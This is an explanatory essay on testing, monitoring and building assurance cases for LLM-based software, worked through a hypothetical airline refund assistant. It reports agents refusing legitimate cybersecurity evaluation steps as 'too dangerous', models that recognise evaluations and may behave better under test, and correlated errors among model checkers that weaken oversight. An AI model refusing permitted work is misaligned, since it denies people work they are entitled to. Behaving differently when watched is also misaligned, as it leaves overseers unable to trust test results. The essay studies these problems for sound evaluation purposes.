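In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate two quantities that people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. In an example with 100 tasks run ten times each, the standard error is 0.7 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.1 for generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, notes that two models may therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly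 in generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues recommend a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each LLM. In many cases this gives narrower margins of error, but it requires more assumptions. It also shows where the variation comes from. The tested LLMs averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. On the first set, which covered small tables of data, results were fairly consistent for each question but differed more between questions. On the second, which covered whether arguments were logically valid, results varied more between runs of the same question. Adding questions would help most with the first set, while repeating runs would be relatively more useful for the second.

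Repeated runs are also necessary for estimating pass^k, and they reveal tasks on which the assistant succeeds only sometimes. The Princeton researchers want NIST to make them a basic requirement, a request they made in comments on a broader draft guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened the draft for comment until 31 March 2026.

Engineers should hold back some tasks until the final test. If they adjust the prompt until it passes a set of tests, the score on those tests will overstate how well the software handles new tasks. The international network suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final measurement. An airline with 1,000 tasks would then have only 200 to 300 for its final score, so it may need to write more tasks than expected.

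### Which tests do teams write?

People still do much of the checking. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed agents in use and found that 74% of respondents relied on human checks, 52% on model graders and 42% on rules. In its case studies, every team that used model graders also used human review. Some sent low-confidence cases to experts and checked a random sample of the rest. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) similarly found that practitioners wanted automated evaluation but relied heavily on intuition, user feedback and expert opinion. In *Testing the Untestable?* (2025), Magalhaes and colleagues examined reports by 99 students who had built LLM applications and found that even these beginners mixed manual and automated methods, commonly exploratory testing, unit tests and repeated changes to prompts.

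Automated tests mostly cover the conventional parts of the software. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that developers tested AI agents mainly with ordinary regression tests. Tests of forbidden actions, malicious content and sequences of tool calls were much less systematic.

The best evidence about which tests find faults comes from *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* by Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026). They studied ten widely used open-source agents, looking closely at the part of the harness that depends on the model's output. In the refund assistant, this would include the code that reads the requested amount and compares it with the fare. On average, the agents' existing tests ran only 44% of the lines in this part.

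A test can run a line of code without catching a mistake in it, so the researchers also used mutation testing. A tool makes small deliberate errors in the code, such as changing "at most the fare" to "at least the fare", and counts how many cause a test to fail. The agents' tests caught 34% of these errors on average, ranging from 4% for RD-Agent to 71% for Kimi Code, so thorough testing is possible.

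Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses an LLM to write tests for this code and tells the LLM what data and conditions each component expects. The tests detected 43 of 250 past bugs in the agents, while the best existing tool's tests detected two. In current versions, HarnessTester's tests found 122 bugs, 88 previously unknown. These results are a strong reason to test the harness more, but the new tests still missed most of the past bugs.

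Many tests like these don't need to call a model. An engineer can feed the harness a prepared reply containing a request for a refund of minus £210, an amount written in words or the same request twice. The correct response is then easy to define, and the result doesn't vary. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends unit tests for all the deterministic parts of an agent, and detailed records of each run for checking the LLM's behaviour.

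### Finding the cause of a failure

A test may fail because of a problem with the assistant, the grader, the simulated customer or the answer key, or because a tool timed out. To find the cause, an engineer needs more than the record used to replay a customer's disputed answer. The international network recommends also keeping the grader's inputs and outputs, the provider's name, the exact version of the code and the scoring settings.

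Because nobody can read every record, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests which to read first, including those for tasks whose results vary between runs, cases near the pass mark, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. In one of its examples, agents did unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity challenges. The records showed that some had refused to carry out key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". Without the records, the researchers might have mistaken these refusals for a lack of skill. A search for words such as "sorry" found only some of the refusals, because the agents phrased them in many ways.

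**Fixed seeds** help an engineer reproduce a failure or compare two versions on the same random bookings and tool faults. They mislead when the goal is to estimate a success rate, because 20 runs with the same seed on a deterministic server amount to one run. IMDA suggests lowering the temperature if results vary a lot. This makes the test steadier, but the score applies to customers only if they get the same setting.

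When a release contains several changes and does worse than the old version, the engineer can retest it with one change removed at a time. For a release with a new prompt, a new model, a new search tool and a new refund form, this takes four more tests, while testing every remaining combination would take 14. If removing the new prompt restores the success rate, the prompt is at least part of the cause. Anthropic identified the harmful prompt line in Claude Code this way. Adding the new prompt alone to the old version then shows whether it does harm by itself or only in combination with the other changes.

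Removing one change at a time can fail to reveal the cause of a fault when two changes each produce it on their own. Suppose the new prompt and the new refund form each make the assistant leave out the £30 fee. Removing either one leaves the other in place, so the fault remains and neither appears to matter. If no single removal helps, the engineer has to try removing changes in pairs, or start from the old version and add the changes one by one.

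### Staged release

Even a large test set contains only requests that somebody thought to include. In a staged release, the airline gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen group of customers and compares their results with everyone else's. If the results are good, it gradually enlarges the group.

Suppose the airline has 10,000 conversations a day, sends 5% of them to the new version, and can tell which ones went wrong. If the new version lowers the success rate from 90% to 87%, the airline needs only about 1,030 conversations with it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, because the group using the old version is so large. The test would take just over two days and cause about 31 extra failures. Releasing the new version to everyone would cause about 300 extra failures a day.

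The airline won't know the right answer for every live conversation, but it can apply the invariant checks to all of them, count complaints and corrected refunds, and have people review a random sample. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that organisations that use agents are best placed to define what counts as a failure, since they know their customers and the rules they work under.

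The airline can also run the new version on copies of live requests without sending its replies or letting it issue refunds. This puts no customer at risk, but it works well only for the first reply. After that, the customer is responding to the old assistant, as in a replayed conversation.

Monitoring needs to continue after the full release, because customers' questions change and a provider may alter the model. A March 2026 NIST publication describes a growing need to monitor AI systems in real use, as well as testing them beforehand. IMDA recommends repeating the tests after any significant change to the model, the prompt or connected systems.

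A staged release protects customers only if the airline can quickly restore the old version. Restoring it won't recover money the assistant has already refunded by mistake, so the airline should also limit the total the new version can pay out during the trial.

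## How low a failure rate can testing establish?

A cap on payouts limits what an airline can lose through its assistant's mistakes, but the airline also needs to know how often the worst mistakes will happen. Suppose the assistant handles 3,000 test conversations and never refunds the wrong person. An assistant that makes this mistake once in every 5,000 conversations would still pass the test more often than not. Testers can therefore only put an upper limit on the failure rate, and showing that a failure is rare takes a very large number of tests.

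### The rule of three

If each conversation fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n conversations all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the upper limit, testers look for the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs the limit is 0.1%, because a higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. One failure in the 3,000 runs raises the limit to about 0.16%.

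Each tenfold reduction in the limit takes ten times as many runs:

| Failure rate to establish | Clean runs needed | Failures at that rate with 10,000 requests a day | With a billion requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 a day | 1 million a day |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 every 100 days | 1,000 a day |
| Below 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 every 274 years | 1 a day |

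The airline, with 10,000 conversations a day, might tolerate a one-in-a-million failure, but the provider of a popular model probably can't. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people send language models billions of requests a day. At a billion requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 1,000 times a day, yet a test of 1,000 runs has only a 0.1% chance of revealing it. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, the provider would have to check every request for three days and find no failures.

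### Aviation's billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before LLMs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a civil aircraft requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one system. Even 10,000 copies running in parallel would need 34 years. The target is reasonable because even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft operating over 30 years would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft may have many critical systems.

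*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, tests a possible shortcut called a reliability growth model. The model tracks how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, then extends the trend. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% by the sixth version. On that trend, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

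Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing goes on because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first and programmers fix them first, leaving the rare ones. In one military system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

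Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process test inputs quickly. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing could be enough. LLM assistants have a similar advantage because an airline can run thousands of test conversations at once without waiting for customers.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the reliability of the test oracle, which judges the results, had become a more important source of doubt. If a grader misses 30% of failures, 3,000 apparently clean runs provide only as much evidence as 2,100, and the limit rises to 0.14%. False alarms are a bigger problem in long tests. A grader that wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000 would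 produce 3,000 false alarms in three million runs, all of which people would have to check.

### Can other evidence fill the gap?

Engineers usually know things about a system besides its test results, such as who built it and how well similar systems have worked. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge with the test results. Before testing, the engineer assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities using the results.

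Littlewood and Strigini had already used this approach in 1993, and it did not rescue the aviation target. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge, the chance that a system will run for another t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An observer who already had strong grounds for confidence would give it better odds, but almost entirely because of those grounds. To conclude after 1,000 hours that the system has an even chance of lasting a million, the observer must essentially have believed it before the test.

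Evidence other than testing is rarely strong enough to establish a very low failure rate. If a company's development method has succeeded on all ten of its previous projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will succeed on the next is 11/12, or about 92%. A mathematical proof may contain a mistake or rest on a wrong description of the world. Backup versions written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, much as copies of one model do. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all this evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

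They did not claim that software can never be that reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for this came from running many switches for a long time, so nobody could have had it before the switches went into use.

Engineers drew opposite lessons from this argument. By 2011, some rejected probabilities for design faults altogether. Others argued that because nobody could demonstrate the aviation target, regulators were right to certify aircraft software on the basis of good development practice alone. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both groups. In their view, one benefit of using probabilities is that engineers can see how little reason they have for confidence. They also denied having set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because the limit depends on the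 system and the evidence. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was allowed to fail at most once in 10⁷ demands, and the limit for a later British design was once in 10⁹.

Their most useful later suggestion is to estimate the probability that software is perfect, meaning it has no fault of the relevant kind. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the code comparing a refund with the fare has no bug, and think any bug would cause one failure in 1,000 uses. After 3,000 tests without a failure, they can be 99.5% sure that the code has no bug. If a bug would cause only one failure in a million uses, the same tests leave their confidence at about 90%.

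This works for the ordinary code around a model, which could plausibly be perfect, but it is much less useful for the model's output. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software discards unlikely tokens, sampling can in principle produce any reply, including a disastrous one.

### When clean runs count for less

The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same, that the runs are independent, and that the test inputs resemble those in real use. LLM products often violate all three.

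An update creates a new system, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it might be. If the airline changes its assistant every week, each version handles at most 70,000 conversations. Even if none of them fails, the test shows only that the failure rate is probably no higher than about one in 23,000. Results from last week's version are still relevant, but nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two versions are, and so how much the old results should count.

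Runs are often not independent either. A test of 3,000 conversations might consist of 100 prompts repeated 30 times. If the assistant always fails on certain prompts, the repeats add no information and the limit is 3% rather than 0.1%. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures on Humanity's First Exam followed this pattern.

A shared model can also make many conversations fail together. For example, a fault in handling dates might appear on one day in 1,000 and spoil all 10,000 conversations that day. The long-run failure rate would be 0.1%, but a month of testing would have a 97% chance of missing every bad day, and testers could then conclude from 300,000 clean conversations that the rate was below 0.001%. Other airlines that use the same model might have the same bad days, so their clean records wouldn't be independent evidence.

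The third assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because a failure rate applies only to a particular mix of inputs. A test based on ordinary weeks would contain few of the questions that customers ask during a strike. Attackers break the assumption completely, since they choose the inputs most likely to cause a failure.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, so it may fail more often with customers than its clean test runs suggest.

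OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports increased signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being evaluated. Outside testers had already had difficulty with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to the AI news site Transformer, references to being evaluated appeared much more often in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-6 Astra may have recognised evaluations even more often than those references suggest, since it puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before release and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

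If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of them, only 600 of 3,000 clean runs provide information about real use. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate then rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. Nobody knows what percentage of tests a model recognises, so testers can't make this correction reliably. The problem is probably worse for misconduct, such as cheating or deception, than for honest mistakes, such as misreading a fare, which a model would be likely to make in tests as well as in real use.

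Making tests more realistic should help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an attempt to forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating the company's internal use of its coding agent. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A test run with no failures doesn't show how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test prompt by measuring the probability that the model responds with a given bad answer, even if that answer never appears. They then use the highest probabilities in a small set of prompts to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

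For a prompt with probability p, they calculate a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that among the highest scores,

ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The team finds a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extends the line. In terms of the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by a constant. Here is an invented example in which the constant is one half:

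| Number of prompts | Riskiest prompt's chance of a bad answer | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A conventional test of the first 1,000 prompts, with one answer each, would almost certainly find no bad answers. The forecast is that among 100,000 prompts, at least one will probably produce a bad answer about one in every ten times it is run.

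Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their versions without safety training. In most of the experiments, the bad answer was one fixed sentence. The team could calculate its probability, however small, by multiplying the network's probabilities for its tokens, without waiting for the sentence to appear.

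They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the failure probability of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

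In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a telling keyword, a measure closer to what a developer wants to know. The average error was a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 orders of magnitude).

The longest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of prompts, but they could not check this. Each forecast also relies on only ten scores, so an unusual set of test prompts can distort it. The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it accounts for more customers, but not for new kinds of customers or for attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

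### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Looking for one fixed sentence misses every other way of giving the same harmful answer. Sampling whole answers avoids this, but is slow when bad answers are rare. Angell and colleagues found a faster way, called importance sampling. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful behaviour by adding a direction to its internal state, sample from the copy, and correct for the change. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to

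(its probability in the original model) / (its probability in the unsafe copy)

If harmful answers are 1,000 times as likely in the copy, each one counts as a thousandth of an answer. If 50 of 500 samples from the copy are then harmful, the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. 500 clean samples from the original would establish only that the rate is below 0.6%.

On five small open models, the estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Ordinary sampling had already shown that a single answer can be misleading. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer.

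The researchers also had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. The table shows the estimated chance of a harmful answer to one question, about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and to the riskiest of its 25 rewordings:

| Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | About 1 in a million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 1 in 8 million | 28% |
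| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

These are the worst cases, but an attacker needs to find only one. A tester who asked Phi-4 the original question 3,000 times would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was an easier test than the one Jones and colleagues used, because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first. The split was also random, so nearly all the requests in the second group were rewordings of questions that also had rewordings in the first.

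Other methods are at an earlier stage. Angell and colleagues mention work by Dorman and colleagues, also from 2026, that searches for rare outputs with a different sampling technique. In their experiments, Dorman and colleagues measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple children's stories, not safety failures.

Importance sampling will usually underestimate the failure rate if the unsafe copy rarely makes a kind of mistake that the original sometimes makes. The experiments covered single answers from models that don't reason at length, so they don't show how well the method works for agents. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which an airline that rents a hosted model doesn't have. The provider could run the estimates for the airline, but someone would first have to specify which bad answers to look for and build a judge that recognises them.

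## What can an assurance case for LLM-based software rest on?

Testing can show an airline that its assistant rarely refunds the wrong amount, but not that it never will. To decide whether to trust the assistant with real money, the airline has to combine its test results with what it knows about the payment software, the staff and the model's provider. Engineers set out this kind of reasoning in an assurance case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

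### Claims, argument and evidence

The main claim has to be specific enough that evidence could disprove it. "The assistant is safe" is too vague, but "automatic refunds will never cost the airline more than £150,000 in a day" is specific enough. Engineers split the main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The argument explains why the main claim must be true if the smaller ones are.

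An assurance case needs a sound argument as well as good evidence. Suppose the payment software rejected all 500 test refunds that exceeded the fare. This supports the claim that the software blocks such refunds. To conclude that the assistant can't overpay a customer, the case must also assume that every payment goes through that software. If the assistant can also issue vouchers through another system, the conclusion is false even though every test result is correct. A case should therefore state its assumptions so that reviewers can look for facts that contradict them.

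### From a requirement to a line of code

Aviation has one of the strictest traditions of software assurance. Regulators in the US and Europe accept DO-178C, an industry standard, for showing that aircraft software is fit for use. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes the standard as requiring deterministic behaviour and extensive testing. The standard also requires traceability, in more detail where a failure would have more serious consequences.

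For the most critical software, engineers link each general requirement to detailed requirements, each detailed requirement to code, and all the requirements to tests. They can then follow the links down to find requirements that nobody implemented, and up to find code that no requirement explains, which might do something nobody asked for.

Engineers then check which code the tests ran. If a line never ran, there may be a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there. At the strictest level, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a program rejects a refund that exceeds either the fare or £100, the tests must include one refund that exceeds only the fare and one that exceeds only £100.

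An airline could apply all of this to the code that checks refunds, but to very little of the model:

| Step | Code that checks refunds | The model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Never refund more than the fare | Explain the refund rules correctly |
| Detailed requirement | Reject any amount above the fare | None |
| Code | One line that compares two numbers | Billions of weights set by training |
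| Review | A reader can see whether the line is right | Reading the weights reveals little |
| Coverage | Tests show whether the line ran | Almost any prompt runs nearly all the code |

The second row is missing for the model because nobody writes detailed requirements for weights. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification of a learned component is its training examples. The report recommends writing requirements for the data instead, including how much there must be and how it must vary.

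The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) warns that an auditor can't judge a model's safety by looking at its code, and that design and code reviews may provide little evidence of unsafe behaviour.

Code coverage is easy to achieve but gives engineers almost no information. A network does much the same arithmetic for every prompt, so testing it with the prompt "hello" could run nearly every line of the program that computes the answer.

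Tracing a failure back to its cause is hard too. The National Academies' report on safety-critical applications says traceability has so far been "virtually impossible" for models trained on such large amounts of data. Interpretability research can sometimes identify the neurons behind an answer, but it doesn't link them to a requirement.

The defence report nevertheless finds that existing assurance practices apply to software with learned parts. This is in tension with its doubts about reviews, but it makes sense for the product as a whole, because an airline can still record exactly which model it uses, test the general requirements and trace every requirement that ordinary code implements.

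### A case for the refund assistant

Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 requests a day. It can refund up to £100 by itself, and ordinary code sends any larger refund to a member of staff. If 0.5% of requests end in a wrong automatic refund, that makes 50 a day. Each costs the airline at most £100, so the expected loss is at most £5,000 a day.

That figure depends on the error rate. If an update made every request go wrong, the loss could reach £1 million in a day, and an attacker who sent extra requests could push it higher. The airline therefore adds a counter, also in ordinary code, that stops automatic refunds before the day's total passes £150,000. The worst case is then a loss of £150,000 a day, whatever the model does. Genuine refunds also count towards the total, so the airline can't set the limit at £5,000. If genuine refunds normally add up to £100,000 a day, a limit of £150,000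 leaves some room for busy days.

The main parts of the case rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Rests on | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic refund exceeds £100 or the fare | Code outside the model | The assistant has another way to pay |
| Automatic refunds total at most £150,000 a day | Code outside the model | The counter misses a payment |
| At most 0.5% of requests end in a wrong automatic refund | Tests, then checks of live cases | The model or the customers change |
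| Staff catch most mistakes in larger refunds | People | Staff approve requests without reading them |

The second claim is less trivial than it looks, because the race condition can make the counter lose an addition when two processes update it at once. The airline needs a lock on the counter and a test that sends many refunds simultaneously.

For the third claim, suppose 5,000 varied test conversations contain 15 wrong refunds, a rate of 0.3%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is then about 0.46%, which is just low enough to support the claim. After release, the airline has to keep checking a random sample of live cases.

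The fourth claim needs its own measurements. Princeton University's submission distinguishes augmentation, where a person approves the output before it takes effect, from automation, where nobody does. It says that moderate reliability may be enough for augmentation, but that researchers have barely measured how well people and agents work together on multi-step tasks. Staff who see hundreds of correct refunds in a row may stop reading them carefully. The airline can test this by planting some incorrect refunds and counting how many the staff approve.

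The refund limit might block thousands of genuine refunds on the day of a strike, and an attacker could use it up on purpose. Smaller limits per customer and per hour would make such an attack harder. Princeton University also recommends ways to undo an agent's actions, especially where no person checks them first. The airline could hold each payment for a day to give staff time to cancel a bad batch.

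None of this code controls what the assistant tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had said. If the assistant promises £400 in a chat, the airline may have to pay it later, outside the daily limit. The main claim therefore covers only automatic refunds. False promises need a separate claim, which has to rest mostly on tests. The airline can reduce this risk by having ordinary code write the sentence that states the refund.

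The company that trained the model holds some of the evidence. In January 2024, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning published a list of 81 risks, based on its analysis of how LLMs are built and used. One of the most serious is that faulty text written by LLMs ends up in the data that trains later ones. The institute's co-founder, Gary McGraw, places 23 of the risks inside closed models, where customers can't see them. He told the security company Duo that the owners of these models make decisions about the risks without explaining those decisions. An airline can list these 23 risks as assumptions in its assurance case, but it can't supply evidence that they are under control.

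### Two checks with the same blind spot

The airline might add a second model to check each refund before payment. Suppose two such checks each miss 1% of wrong refunds. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 0.01% will get past both. But this is right only if the errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one check doesn't make a miss by the other any more likely. If both checks have the same miss rate, p, the general formula is

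P(both miss) = p² + φp(1 − p)

The correlation, φ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both checks always miss the same refunds. For p = 1%:

| Correlation | Chance that both miss | Missed out of 10,000 wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 |
| 0.39 | 0.40% | 40 |
| 1 | 1% | 100 |

The third value is a measurement from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

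Kohli converts the correlation, φ, into a number of effective votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models. Nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. As k grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/φ, about 2.6, so adding hundreds of similar models would hardly help.

These models were wrong about a third of the time, often on questions that divided people too, so the correlation between rare mistakes about refunds might be quite different. But the number of effective votes stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on other tasks, some of which were much easier for the panel.

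Better models may not solve the problem of correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

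Software engineers met this problem long before LLMs. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the system uses the majority output. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write a missile-launch program from one specification and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority of three, and 68% of possible trios never failed.

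The benefit was smaller in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), which used twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote of five programs raised the average share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all the versions, the vote achieved less than 30% of the gain expected from independence. A second check is therefore worth having, but an assurance case should use a measured rate of both checks failing together instead of multiplying their separate failure rates.

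Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. If the airline's refund rules are vague, two models may well misread them in the same way, and rewriting the rules could help more than adding a third model.

A check that isn't an LLM is more likely to fail for different reasons than an LLM does. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that average measures of independence can miss the value of an outside check that matters on only a few questions. It mentions a system that calls a logic solver when five models split three to two. This would be too weak for refunds, because it does nothing when all the models agree on a wrong answer, as Kohli's nine models did on 29 of the 1,000 items. The airline's code should compare every refund with the fare. Even then, the code and the model can both fail if they read the fare from the same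 incorrect record.

### Exclude, measure or confine?

People who accept all this evidence still disagree about where to use such models. The New Lines Institute (2026), a US think tank, supports keeping them out of critical functions. It argues that machine learning is difficult or impossible to integrate with safety-critical applications, and that this will continue to limit its benefits sharply. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that society still judges safety-critical systems by risk thresholds from the first analyses of nuclear systems. Governments haven't agreed on thresholds for AI, and Khlaaf and West want democratic debate about how much harm is acceptable.

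In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, George Pappas, who chaired the Academies' committee on safety-critical applications, contrasts the 95% or 97% accuracy that can satisfy machine-learning researchers with the one error in a billion that safety engineers want. The comparison is rough, because the committee's 97% is the share of photographs that a 2019 algorithm classified correctly, while aviation's target is a rate per hour of operation. But no plausible conversion between the two measures would close the gap.

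Pappas's committee wants engineers to design systems that reach the target even though their learned parts can't. A car might use radar and lidar when its camera fails to recognise an object, or a component might report low confidence and hand over control. The second method suits LLM agents less well at present, because their confidence ratings barely separate successes from failures.

Others would accept statistical evidence, including evidence from use. The Princeton group recommends setting reliability thresholds that an agent must meet before it leaves testing, with higher thresholds for a chatbot that handles money than for an internal research assistant. It also wants regular retesting and an incident-reporting system like aviation's.

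One model for an assurance case is IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety systems, which ties the required failure rate to the consequences of a failure. For a protective function that operates only occasionally, the lowest safety level allows up to one failure in ten demands and the highest up to one in 10,000. By the rule of three, 30,000 representative runs without a failure would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most one in 10,000. That many runs is feasible for an LLM. But the standard also requires rigorous development, so the missing steps in traceability are still a problem.

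Measurement works well for software that handles refunds, where mistakes cost little and are common enough to count, but it works poorly for rare disasters, because evidence from use comes only after people have taken the risk. The Princeton group accepts this limit, and wrote in March 2026 that no current agent was close to reliable enough to work alone in critical infrastructure.

The remaining approach is to limit what the model can do and how much damage it can cause. BIML's version begins with the design of the particular system, even if that system only uses somebody else's LLM. Help Net Security's *LLMs are everywhere in your stack and every layer brings new risk* summarises similar guidance to give a model as few permissions as possible, pass every tool call through a strict check, and move rules out of prompts and into code. Nuclear and civil engineers have long used robust designs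 in the same way, to protect against events whose probability they can't estimate.

A limit in code also covers behaviour that nobody predicted. The £150,000 cap works against a bad update, a clever customer and a fault that no researcher has yet described, because money leaves the airline through a single point where code can check the amount. A model that advises a doctor has no such point, since its whole effect comes from words that somebody may act on. Limits also make a product less useful, since denying an assistant access to bookings prevents legitimate refunds as well as mistaken ones.

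For the refund assistant, developers should first limit what the model can do, then measure the errors it still makes within those limits. Where one mistake could be fatal and no simple check exists, it is better to exclude the model from the decision. An airline shouldn't let the same model decide by itself whether an aircraft with a reported fault is fit to fly.

### What the rules require in late 2026

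The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty of reliability. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Their instructions must state their accuracy and how the provider measured it. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which providers may achieve through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Article 15 sets no numerical limit on failures, so a provider has to argue that its own level is appropriate.

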